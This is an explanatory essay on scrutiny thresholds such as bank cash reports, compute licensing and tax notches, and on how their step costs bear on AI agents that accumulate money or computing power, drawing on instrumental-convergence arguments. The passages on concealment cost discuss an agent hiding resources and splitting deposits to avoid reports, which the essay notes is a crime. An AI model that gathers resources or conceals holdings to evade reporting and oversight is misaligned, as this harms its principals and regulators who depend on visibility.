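# Scrutiny thresholds and the step costs of holding more money and computing power

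## Why holding more can attract more scrutiny

Many legal duties depend on size. A business can grow for years under one set of rules, then come under another when it reaches a threshold set by a legislature or regulator. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks for a person or company with little supervision, can reach these thresholds when they gather money or computing power on someone's behalf.

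Suppose an agent manages a chain of coin laundries in the United States and tells an employee when to take the cash to the bank. In spring a normal deposit is $9,000. By autumn the employee brings in $11,000. The larger deposit is just as lawful, but it obliges the bank to send a Currency Transaction Report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank also has to record who brought the money in, with details such as a Social Security number and a driver's licence. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet for bank customers, explains that there is no general ban on handling large amounts of cash and that the bank must file the report whatever the reason for the deposit. Two deposits of $5,500 on the same day count as $11,000.

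The federal regulation, which eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* reproduces as it stood in June 2026, requires reports of cash transactions of more than $10,000, so it covers a deposit of $10,001 but not one of exactly $10,000. An unremarkable $9,000 deposit at a bank normally produces no report, but banks also report transactions that they find suspicious. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) gives the usual minimum for those reports as $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and on whether the bank can identify a suspect. In parts of Texas and New Mexico, currency exchangers, cheque cashers and money transmitters must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses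 Along the Southwest* (2026).

The $10,000 figure is a scrutiny threshold, a size above which a rule requires reporting, identification, a licence or closer oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to those above the value than to those below it. In the laundry case, the quantity is the cash moved through the bank in a day by or for one person, and the value is $10,000. The depositor faces the scrutiny but the bank does most of the paperwork, so a threshold can burden a party other than the one the government wants to watch.

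Governments use thresholds to keep obligations roughly in proportion to risk and to spare small organisations. For example, federal labour law exempts US businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping duties. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds have a weakness, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides everyone into two groups. The laundries do not become more dangerous between $10,000 and $10,001, but the scrutiny changes all at once, and where scrutiny is costly, the cost jumps too. This jump is called a step cost, or notch, and it can leave a slightly larger holder worse off than a smaller one.

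### Why agents with different goals would gather the same resources

Step costs would matter little if few agents had reason to accumulate anything. The argument that most agents would have a reason goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that appeared in conference proceedings the following year. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless they are explicitly counteracted, and he included acquiring resources among them.

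The standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to pay for chess books and tutors. Seeking both follows from the goal and doesn't have to be programmed separately. On this argument, breaking into computers and robbing banks also follow from the goal, because it gives no weight to harm to others.

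The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separates an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Final goals can differ enormously. One agent might count the grains of sand on a beach while another calculates digits of pi. Some instrumental goals would make success more likely for many different final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. More computing power lets an agent think faster or for longer, and spare resources can pay for backups and defences. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have no drive to fill in a tax return, but doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with most of their other aims. An agent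 that gathers money would have the same kind of reason to comply with such rules.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found these arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and tried to express them mathematically. Critics doubt that a randomly chosen goal would favour gathering resources at all. Even if the thesis is right, how far an agent goes in gathering resources depends on the downsides of doing so. In Bostrom's example, an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to keep checking that it had made exactly 32, but only if acquiring them had no relevant downside for the agent. Each further check is worth less than the one before, so even a small downside would eventually outweigh the benefit of checking again.

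Bostrom's strongest case likewise concerns an agent that has no serious rivals and has technology that lets it expand using very few resources. He wrote that for agents without such technology, acquiring more may often not be worth the resources it takes, and that the same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. He added that strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understood.

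The laundry agent is in that second, more crowded world. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Money differs from these because it has value only while other people honour it, and most of it sits in accounts that banks control. Rented computing power sits in someone else's data centre. An agent that gathers either one does so through a company that keeps records, can cut off access and may have a legal duty to tell the government. Omohundro's 2013 essay recommends a legal and enforcement structure for autonomous systems, modelled on the one that restrains people. Rules with thresholds are a part of such a structure that already exists.

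### Four costs of holding more

"Scrutiny" covers several burdens that don't necessarily grow together. Compliance cost is the money and time that a holder, or a company dealing with the holder, must spend on the forms, records, identity checks, licences and waiting that a rule requires. This cost is small for the $11,000 deposit, because the employee shows a document and the bank files a report.

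Exposure is how much others can learn about a holder and how likely they are to act on it. The deposit adds a name and an amount to a government database, which is harmless if nobody looks. The expected loss is the chance that someone acts on the information multiplied by the loss if they do. For an honest laundry, both may be close to zero, but an agent whose owner would rather stay unnoticed could face a large expected loss from the same form.

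Protection cost is what a holder spends to keep resources from being taken, frozen or shut off. Omohundro expected a goal-seeking system to harden itself physically, store its data redundantly in different places and defend its computers against intrusion. Bostrom listed backup systems and perimeter defences among the possible uses of extra resources. A larger holding may therefore need more protection, but it also provides more resources for protection, and it is not obvious from the theory which effect is larger.

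Concealment cost is what a holder spends or forgoes to keep resources from being noticed. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, listed hiding resources among the defensive strategies that self-preservation leads to. The laundry agent could hide growth by leaving cash in a safe, where it earns nothing, or by turning customers away. It could also tell the employee to deposit $7,500 in the morning and the rest in the afternoon. Splitting the deposit to avoid the report is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even though the money is clean.

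These costs affect one another. Compliance usually raises exposure. Concealment lowers exposure but can raise the cost of protection, since a full safe attracts thieves in a way that a bank balance does not. Exposure can even be worthwhile. Bostrom pointed out that an agent may lose good deals if potential partners cannot trust it, and something similar happens between banks and their customers. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the department was considering raising the reporting thresholds and giving banks credit for how long they had known a client. PYMNTS noted that he offered no new figures or timetable. If the proposal becomes a rule, a long and visible history could lead to lighter reporting, which would favour an old customer over an agent that opened its account last month.

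### Stocks, flows and single events

Whether "holding more" brings an agent over a threshold depends on what the rule measures. Some rules measure a stock, which is an amount held at a given moment. For example, US banks with $250 billion or more in total assets face heightened supervision from the Federal Reserve. Others measure a flow, which is an amount that moves over a period, such as the yearly revenue in the labour-law exemption. A rule can also apply to a single event, such as training an AI model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used a total of more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, no longer in force, used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

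Only a stock threshold measures holdings directly. The cash rule measures a flow, so it can miss great wealth. If the laundries' ordinary takings were $9,000 on each of 250 banking days, the account would receive $2.25 million in a year without one Currency Transaction Report. An agent whose customers pay electronically could collect far more, because the rule covers only notes and coins. But someone who withdraws $11,000 in cash and deposits it again a week later triggers two reports without becoming any richer.

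The gap between holding computing power and crossing a threshold is even wider for training runs. A computing cluster that sustains 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second would pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 116 days of continuous training. One that is a tenth as fast would take a little over three years, while a cluster a hundred times larger would never trigger a rule about training if it only ran finished models. Bommasani and colleagues observe that developers are moving computation from training models to running them, which is called inference. As that continues, training thresholds become a worse measure of how much computing power anyone has.

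The kind of measure also affects how long the burden lasts. A holder above a stock threshold stays above it until it sells something or the rule changes. A flow threshold depends on pace, so a holder that grows slowly may reach the same size without crossing it. An event threshold applies to one decision, and a holder can often anticipate it. Developers can estimate the computation for a training run before they start, but they find out how many people use a model only after its release, which makes it hard to stay below a threshold based on user numbers.

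Who does the counting also matters. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which resulted in little visible compliance. For cash, the bank does the counting and faces penalties of its own.

### Comparing cloud purchases with bank deposits

In September 2023 the news site Semafor reported that the White House was planning an executive order under which the Commerce Department would make cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon disclose when a customer bought computing resources above a certain threshold. The order was not final, and the article did not give the threshold. It compared the plan to banks' "know-your-customer" (KYC) policies, citing the law on cash transactions above $10,000 as an example. Strictly, KYC rules require a provider to establish who its customer is and who stands behind the customer,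 whereas the cash rule requires reporting. The cloud proposal was closer to the cash rule, though reports are of little use unless the customer has been reliably identified.

In both schemes, a company that already keeps accounts for its customers does the measuring and reports the result to the government, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong. The hope was that American officials would learn early if, for example, a company in the Middle East began to build a powerful language model on Amazon's servers. Microsoft, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, supported checks of this kind, but others feared a surveillance programme.

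The comparison is weaker on where to set the threshold. Inflation makes a fixed dollar threshold stricter over time, because $10,000 buys less and so catches smaller transactions. A fixed computing threshold tends to become looser, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. Semafor's article warned that the threshold might be out of date by the time officials chose it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a threshold that would change with the technology and spare developers not working on the most advanced models. Banks also seldom compete with their depositors, whereas Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, would have had to report a start-up renting its servers to build a rival to ChatGPT under the plan. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, objected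 that harmful tools such as facial recognition need far less computation and would go undetected.

None of this was a cap, which is a size above which a rule forbids holding or acting. That same month in London, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI start-up Conjecture, was recommending a cap on AI companies' computing power. The difference matters to an agent deciding whether to grow, because it can lawfully exceed a reporting threshold if it pays the cost of complying, but it cannot lawfully exceed a cap.

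By late 2026 the United States did have a threshold for remote computing, and it was stricter than a reporting requirement. Under a rule of November 19, suppliers and data centres need a licence when they knowingly provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The unit measures chip speed, added up across chips, so this threshold comes closer than the cash rule to measuring a stock. Linked data centres that share workloads count together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), much as two deposits on the same day do.

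An agent that keeps growing may therefore meet a series of thresholds in money and computing power, with different people measuring its holdings and bearing the costs. Omohundro and Bostrom give reasons to think that more resources would be useful for almost any goal, but they may not be worth having after subtracting the costs of compliance, exposure, protection and concealment. If those costs rise more slowly than holdings, each threshold is only a temporary obstacle to a growing agent. If they rise faster, there is some size beyond which further growth is not worthwhile, whatever the agent's goal. The question is which of these outcomes the jumps in cost at real thresholds produce.

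## What a jump in cost does to the best size to hold

An example with invented numbers shows how a jump in cost can stop one holder from growing and hardly affect another. Suppose that each dollar an AI agent holds brings its principal, the person or company it acts for, 10 cents a year. If the agent holds more than $100,000, a rule imposes $2,000 a year in forms, checks and fees. At exactly $100,000, the principal gains $10,000 a year. One more dollar brings in another 10 cents but triggers the $2,000 cost, which cuts the gain to $8,000.10. The agent should therefore stop at $100,000 unless it can grow well past that point. At $200,000, it brings in $20,000 and the rule still costs $2,000, so the principal gains $18,000.

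### Steps, kinks and caps

Let x be the amount held, T the threshold and C(x) the yearly cost that a rule adds to holding x. With a step, the cost jumps by a fixed amount S as soon as x passes T:

C(x) = 0 if x ≤ T, and C(x) = S if x > T.

*Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a survey of steps in tax law, gives the example of the Saver's Credit, a US tax credit for people who put money into a retirement account. A married couple with an income of $30,000 received a 50% credit on up to $2,000 of savings. At $30,001 the rate fell to 20%, so one more dollar of income could cost the couple $600.

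With a kink, the total cost doesn't jump, but each unit above the threshold costs an extra amount k:

C(x) = 0 if x ≤ T, and C(x) = k(x − T) if x > T.

The US Social Security system has a kink for people who draw a pension while still working. In 2019, pensioners under 66 lost one dollar of current benefits for every two dollars they earned above $17,640 (Gelber, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*). Someone who earned $17,642 therefore lost one dollar.

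A cap, such as the one Connor Leahy proposed for AI companies, sets the condition x ≤ T and has no cost formula. However, a holder willing to break the law might treat the expected fine as a step cost.

A cap of $100,000 would stop the agent in the example there, however much it could gain by growing. A kink of 2 cents per dollar above $100,000 still leaves the agent a gain of 8 cents on each further dollar, so it keeps growing. At $200,000, the kink costs the same as the $2,000 step. At $1 million, the kink costs $18,000 a year, while the step still costs $2,000.

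Many real rules combine a step with a kink. Slemrod describes the property tax in one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, which was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones. The higher rate applied to the whole flat, so crossing the threshold added 1,682.40 shekels to the yearly bill at once, and each further square metre added 54.70 shekels instead of 40.68.

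### The dominated range

To find out how far the agent must grow to recover the step cost, compare what it gains above the threshold with the $10,000 it gains at $100,000:

0.10x − 2,000 = 10,000, so x = 120,000.

At any size between $100,000 and $120,000, the agent is worse off than if it had stopped at $100,000. Economists call these sizes the dominated range. Its width is the step cost divided by the value of each further dollar, here $2,000 / 0.10 = $20,000. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* gives a similar general formula for taxes, in which the width is the jump in tax at the threshold divided by the share of each further unit of income that the taxpayer keeps.

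| Amount held | Value per year | Step cost | Net gain | Step cost as a share of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | 0% |
| $100,001 | $10,000.10 | $2,000 | $8,000.10 | 2% |
| $110,000 | $11,000 | $2,000 | $9,000 | 1.8% |
| $120,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | 1.7% |
| $200,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | 1% |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 | $98,000 | 0.2% |

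As a share of holdings, the step cost falls from 2% just above $100,000 to 1% at $200,000 and 0.2% at $1 million. A single step is therefore proportionally largest for holders that have just crossed the threshold, although further thresholds could add new steps as their holdings grow.

The agent should stop at the threshold if it has limited room to grow or poor returns. If its business can use only $115,000, it does best to hold $100,000 and pay out the rest. If it can use $150,000, it should pass the threshold, because it then gains $13,000 a year instead of $10,000. An agent that makes 20 cents on each dollar must hold another $10,000 to recover the step cost, while one that makes 5 cents must hold another $40,000.

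More agents stop at the threshold if their opportunities run out gradually. Suppose the next dollar is worth 10 cents at $100,000, and this value falls in a straight line to zero at the size the agent would choose without the rule. The extra dollars are worth 5 cents on average, so the agent needs $40,000 of them to cover the $2,000 step cost. It stops at $100,000 unless it would otherwise have chosen more than $140,000. If many such agents faced the rule, many would hold exactly $100,000 and none would hold between $100,000 and $140,000. This is an example of bunching, an excess of people or firms just below a threshold. The empty range above the threshold is at least as wide as the dominated range, and usually wider.

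An agent that is still growing may be right to enter the dominated range for a while. If it has to hold $110,000 this year to reach $150,000 next year, it gives up $1,000 now and gains $3,000 in every later year. Waseem considers a similar case in which earning more this year raises a worker's future wages. As long as a little more income now leads to only a little more later, the dominated range narrows but doesn't disappear. Just above the threshold, the worker still loses almost the full step cost for a future benefit close to zero.

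### When the holder doesn't know where the threshold is

So far the agent has known the threshold exactly. Now suppose it knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between $50,000 and $150,000, with every point equally likely. If it holds $60,000, there is a 10% chance that it has crossed, so its expected cost is 10% of $2,000, or $200. At $70,000 the chance is 20% and the expected cost is $400. Anywhere between the two limits,

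expected cost = $2,000 × (x − $50,000) / $100,000 = $0.02 × (x − $50,000).

Each further dollar now adds 2 cents of expected cost and leaves a net benefit of 8 cents, so there is no size at which the agent should stop. Above $150,000 the agent has certainly crossed the threshold, and each further dollar is again worth the full 10 cents. A large holder still pays $2,000. But because the threshold's location is uncertain, expected cost rises along a slope with a kink at each end instead of jumping, so nobody has a reason to bunch at a particular size.

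Uncertainty about the threshold removes the stopping point only if it covers a range at least as wide as the original dominated range, which was $20,000. If the agent knows that the threshold lies between $95,000 and $105,000, the same $2,000 cost is spread over $10,000, so each further dollar in that range adds 20 cents of expected cost and only 10 cents of value. The agent should then stop at $95,000 unless it can grow beyond $115,000.

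The calculation also treats a 50% chance of losing $2,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $1,000. A cautious principal might disagree and tell the agent to stop earlier. If the agent learns immediately that it has crossed the threshold, it can shrink back below it and avoid the next year's cost. It then knows where the threshold is, so the dominated range applies again.

Official discretion can smooth a step in expected cost, as a secret threshold can. If officials decide case by case whom to examine, and the chance of being examined rises gradually with a holder's size, the expected cost also rises gradually. Banks' reports of suspicious transactions work partly this way, because they depend on staff judgement as well as on an amount. The drawback of either method is that honest holders can't tell what the law requires of them, and some well below the true threshold will spend money preparing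 for it. Slemrod concludes that steps are worse for overall welfare than smooth schedules unless they save administrative costs or make a rule easier to notice, and a secret threshold is by design hard to notice.

### Costs paid once and costs paid every year

The $2,000 in the example recurs every year. A one-off cost of the same size, such as a fee for a first licence, is a much smaller obstacle. An agent that goes $5,000 over the threshold gains $500 a year, which covers a one-off $2,000 in four years but never covers $2,000 a year. If the agent expects to keep its holdings for H years, and if we ignore interest, the extra amount it needs in order to recover a one-off cost is

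$2,000 / ($0.10 × H).

A one-off cost of $20,000 comes to $20,000 a year when spread over one year, $4,000 a year over five years and $1,000 a year over twenty. An agent that will run for many years can almost ignore a one-off cost, while an agent whose principal plans to replace it next year should treat the cost like a yearly one.

Whether the cost is yearly or one-off also matters after the agent has crossed the threshold. If it is yearly, an agent that has drifted up to $110,000 gains by shrinking back to $100,000. If the agent has already paid a one-off cost, shrinking doesn't recover the money, so it has no reason to go back.

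### Evidence from Pakistani tax returns

People respond to steps, though less neatly than the arithmetic implies. The most detailed evidence comes from Pakistan, where in the late 2000s crossing an income limit raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, so every limit was a step. An ordinary graduated income tax has kinks instead, because the higher rate applies only to the income above the limit. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) used Pakistan's system to measure how taxpayers react, and a chapter of Waseem's thesis extends the study by a year.

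The tax rate rose from 0 to 25% over thirteen steps for the self-employed, and from 0 to 20% over twenty steps for wage earners. At an income of 500,000 rupees, worth roughly $6,300 to $8,300 at the time, earning one more rupee added 12,500 rupees to a self-employed person's tax and 5,000 to a wage earner's. The tax also took 12.5% of a self-employed person's further income, so they had to earn another 14,286 rupees to take home as much as they would have at 500,000.

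The data covered all of the roughly 4 million personal income tax returns filed for 2006 to 2009. The filers were far from typical. Fewer than 2% of working-age Pakistanis had registered for the tax, more than 99% of filers were men, and filers were probably more honest with the tax office than people who never filed.

To measure bunching, the two economists sorted taxpayers into income bands 500 rupees wide and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from each threshold. They used the curve to estimate how many people would have been near the threshold without the step. But the thresholds were round numbers, which people with poor records tend to report anyway, and about 60% of the self-employed reported their income in even thousands. The economists therefore left these people out of their main estimates. They also made a separate set of estimates by comparing the thresholds with equally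 round numbers where the tax did not jump.

The number of taxpayers spiked just below every threshold and was unusually low above it. At the thresholds from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees, the excess of self-employed taxpayers was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number that the curve predicted for a single band. Among wage earners, whose steps were smaller, the excess was 0.3 to 0.8 times the predicted number.

But many people remained in the dominated ranges. Waseem compares the number of people in each range with the number expected from the curve, and estimates that 51% to 86% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners did not respond to the step. Self-employed people just above one of these upper thresholds were giving up 2.5% of their gross income, and could have taken home more by earning less. Waseem uses "friction" to mean whatever kept them there, including both the trouble of changing one's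 income and a failure to notice the rule. He estimates that without frictions, bunching would have been 2 to 7 times larger among the self-employed and about 10 times larger among wage earners.

These are the estimates for the self-employed, with incomes in rupees. The last two columns give lower and upper estimates of how people would behave without frictions.

| Threshold | Width of dominated range | Share who did not respond | Cut in income to get below the threshold | Elasticity |
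|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 8,108 | 68% | 27,500–36,000 | 0.11–0.19 |
| 400,000 | 11,111 | 71% | 29,500–42,000 | 0.07–0.17 |
| 500,000 | 14,286 | 51% | 30,500–40,000 | 0.06–0.08 |
| 600,000 | 17,647 | 86% | 31,500–35,500 | 0.03–0.04 |

The elasticity measures how strongly people react to ordinary tax rates. At an elasticity of 0.1, a person who gets to keep 1% more of each extra rupee earns 0.1% more. By that measure these taxpayers were nearly indifferent to tax, yet without frictions many would have cut their incomes by 5 to 10% to get below a threshold, because a step concentrates its whole cost in a short range of income. Someone whose income rose from 500,000 to 530,500 rupees would have paid about 53% of the increase as tax, compared with 10% on income just below the threshold. A holder that would hardly react to a small charge on every dollar may therefore still stop at a step.

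A reform in 2008 provided a check by letting wage earners choose between the old schedule and a new one with kinks. The steps disappeared for anyone who chose the cheaper option. Kleven and Waseem found that bunching at the old thresholds disappeared too, apart from a little at 500,000 rupees, where wage earners could still avoid filing a return by staying below. The new kinks produced hardly any bunching, even though the tax rate above them ranged from 20% to 60%. Around a fifth of those who should have used the new schedule mistakenly worked out their tax on the old one.

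### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Firms also respond to steps, including those created by regulation rather than tax. A French firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the labour ministry detailed information on its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. US firms showed no such bulge.

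In their model, each firm's size depends on its manager's ability. Managers who would otherwise run a firm slightly larger than 49 people stop at 49, while the most able accept the extra cost and grow. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Much of the damage falls on people the rules don't cover. The firms that stay small hire fewer workers, which lowers wages or raises unemployment. The estimated loss is 3.4% of GDP if wages are slow to fall and 1.3% if they adjust freely. Small firms gain because they pay lower wages and avoid the cost of the rules.

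These figures depend on the model as well as the data, but they suggest an important difference from the $2,000 example. The largest part of the French cost rises with the number of employees, so it does not shrink to a negligible share as a firm grows.

### Why people stay in the dominated range

One explanation is that people can't choose their income or holdings to the dollar. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024) model this in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* by assuming that each person has a target income but can choose only among a few opportunities scattered around it. They call the average distance between opportunities lumpiness. Suppose the agent in the $100,000 example can hold only $80,000 or $105,000 because its next investment comes as a single block of $25,000. At $80,000 it gains $8,000 a year, and at $105,000 it gains $10,500 minus $2,000, or $8,500. The agent is right to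 choose $105,000, even though that size is in the dominated range, because it can't hold exactly $100,000. Lumpiness also explains why bunching often spreads out below a threshold instead of forming a single spike.

Anagol and colleagues tested the model on South African tax records. Small businesses that paid a tax practitioner landed closer to the thresholds than those that did not, which suggests that expert help makes targeting more precise, though better-organised businesses may also be more likely to hire a practitioner. In simulations, the usual way of measuring bunching understated elasticities by as much as half when choices were lumpy. If a similar error affected the Pakistani estimates, most would still be modest after doubling.

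The lowest threshold in the South African income tax is a kink, where the rate rises from zero, but individuals and small businesses behaved as though it were a step. Some may have thought that crossing it would make their whole income taxable. Others may have wanted to avoid the trouble of making a tax payment, which would be a real step cost not shown in the tax schedule. Businesses with a paid tax practitioner showed less of this behaviour.

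Gelber and colleagues found clearer evidence of misunderstanding in the Social Security rule described earlier. They used US tax records for everyone born between 1939 and 1954 who had a Social Security number. The rule creates a kink at the earnings limit, but people who go just over the limit also receive slightly higher benefits later, so a well-informed person would have a reason to earn just above it. Nearly all the bunching was below the limit, even at ages when earnings were spread almost evenly around it and among people who had previously earned far more.

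The best-fitting explanation is spotlighting, the mistake of assuming that the marginal rate applies to everything one earns. A pensioner who makes this mistake would expect earnings of $17,642 to cost about $8,800 in benefits, when the true loss is one dollar. Spotlighting leads people to treat a harmless kink as if it were a step, so they give up earnings to avoid an imaginary loss.

### Which frictions a software agent would lack

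These studies are about people and the firms they run, so applying them to software agents is an inference. A careful agent would probably misread fewer rules. It could read the law, work out the cost on both sides of a threshold and tell a kink from a step. It could also check whether the higher cost applies at the threshold itself or only beyond it. Pakistan taxed people at the higher self-employed rates if self-employment provided 50% or more of their income, and Waseem found a cluster of people at exactly 50%, where the higher rates applied. Some may have just reported two equal round numbers, but others may have thought the lower rates still applied at 50%, a mistake that an agent that read the rule would avoid by aiming for 49.9%.

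Inattention and poor records should also matter less for an agent, because it can check its total before every transaction, which few shopkeepers do. The South African businesses with paid practitioners are the closest human comparison, and they were more precise and less likely to treat a kink as a step.

Lumpiness would remain, because much of it comes from outside the agent. Servers come in whole units, customers pay when it suits them, and a rise in an asset's price can push its holder over a threshold overnight. Pakistani wage earners responded less than the self-employed partly because contracts fixed their hours and pay, and an agent tied to long leases or waiting for its principal's approval would have the same difficulty. It might also misread a rule, as language models sometimes do. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake and stop at the same wrong size, whereas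 people misread rules in different ways.

If careful agents do have fewer frictions, more of them would stop exactly at a threshold when that is the best choice, and fewer would stay in the dominated range. A person who mistakes a kink for a step may stop growing needlessly, but an agent that has done the calculation would keep growing. It would also pass a real step whenever it expected to grow far enough beyond it for the gain to outweigh the step.

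## Reporting thresholds for money

Whether a growing agent should stop at a threshold depends on how much the burden increases there. Most US rules on money place very little burden on honest customers, who mainly give up privacy while banks do most of the paperwork. The rules below all come under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which lets FinCEN collect financial records to help investigators trace criminal money.

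| Amount | What the rule measures | Who does the work | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Opening an account | Bank | Nothing, unless investigators ask |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | Cash transactions at certain businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico | Cheque casher, money transmitter or similar business | A report on each transaction |
| $3,000 or more | A single transfer, usually a wire | Bank or money transmitter | Nothing, unless investigators ask |
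| $5,000 or more in most cases | Transactions that a bank finds suspicious | Bank | A confidential report |
| More than $10,000 | Cash that moves in one day | Bank, casino or other financial business | A report with names and identity numbers |

### Identity checks when an account opens

A bank must identify a new customer even if the first deposit is one dollar. It records the person's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For a company, the bank must generally also find out who owns 25% or more of it and name one person who controls it. For most people this takes a few minutes. A holder that can't identify the people behind it can't open a bank account, so a person or company has to open any account that an AI agent uses.

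In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners every time the company opens an account, according to *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a running list from NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors. Bessent also told Congress that he fully supported ending a separate rule that would have made 33 million small domestic businesses report their owners directly to the government. PYMNTS quoted him as saying that foreign companies would still have to report. The bank's own file is therefore often the main record of who is behind a small American company's account.

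Identity checks are also spreading to newer kinds of money. In June 2026, FinCEN and four other agencies proposed requiring issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value in dollars, to verify the identity of their account holders, according to RegAlert's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026).

### The $1,000 orders near the Mexican border

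FinCEN can lower the reporting threshold in a chosen area for up to 180 days at a time. In March 2025 it required cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions of $200 or more. In September 2025 FinCEN replaced that order with one that set the threshold at $1,000. The next order ran from March 7 to September 2, 2026 and also covered areas in Arizona and New Mexico, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order*.

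A new order, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), replaced the previous one the following day. It applies until March 1, 2027 in parts of five Texas counties and three in New Mexico, and no longer covers Arizona or California. FinCEN gave no reason in the order, but a court ruling may explain the change. Harrington and Alonso (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Deter FinCEN Cartel Focus* that on July 13 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for both states, upheld an injunction against the $200 version. Some Texas businesses are exempt because they won their own injunctions.

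A business under the order must check the customer's identity before completing a cash transaction of between $1,000 and $10,000, and then has 30 days to file a report. The clerk must write down a document number even for a longtime customer, because FinCEN does not accept "known customer" as an entry. Banks use the same form for cash above $10,000, so the filing system may warn that the amount is too small, but FinCEN tells businesses to ignore this warning.

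The customer only has to show a document, but the report can cost the business much of what it earns from a small transaction. Suppose a cheque casher makes $15 on a $1,000 cheque and spends $10 on the report. Crossing the threshold then costs the business two-thirds of its income from that customer, and it may charge more or turn such customers away. The $15 is invented, but some banks have given $10 as the cost of a similar report.

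### Transfers of $3,000 or more

Two rules apply to transfers of $3,000 or more. The recordkeeping rule requires a bank or money transmitter to keep details such as the sender's name and address, the amount and the recipient's bank. The travel rule requires it to pass much of this information to the next institution. FinCEN's *Agencies Invite Comment on Proposed Rule under Bank Secrecy Act* describes the combined duty as collecting, retaining and transmitting information. Both rules apply mainly to wires and don't cover card payments or most automated transfers between US bank accounts.

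The government receives no report of an ordinary $3,000 wire, but investigators can later ask for the records. An existing customer hardly notices the rules because the bank already has most of the details. The sender is slightly more exposed because more companies now hold their name.

Since February 2026, banks and money transmitters in Minnesota's Hennepin and Ramsey counties have had to report many transfers abroad of $3,000 or more to FinCEN, which is looking for money stolen from public benefit programmes. The threshold is unchanged, but these transfers are much more exposed because firms previously only had to keep records of them. Firms must now supply the recipient's date of birth, phone number and email address, and state whether the money came from a government contract or benefit. National Law Review's *FinCen Renews its Focus on Minnesota* gives February 6, 2027 as the end date.

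### Suspicious activity reports

A bank usually has to file a suspicious activity report when a transaction of $5,000 or more appears to involve money laundering or another crime. The minimum is generally $25,000 if the suspected crime isn't money laundering and the bank can't identify a suspect. There is no minimum if a member of the bank's staff is involved. For money services businesses, the threshold can be as low as $2,000.

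The bank describes in its own words what happened and why it looked wrong, and it must not tell the customer about the report. The customer therefore has no form to fill in and almost no compliance cost, but may face much more serious consequences. Investigators may start asking questions, or the bank may decide the account isn't worth the risk and close it. A customer can't calculate these consequences in advance the way a taxpayer can calculate a higher tax bill.

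Financial institutions filed 4.7 million of these reports in the year to September 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Many concern people who appear to be avoiding the $10,000 cash threshold, so staying just below it can attract more attention than crossing it. The Pakistani taxpayers who reported incomes just below a threshold did not attract extra scrutiny by doing so.

### Currency transaction reports above $10,000

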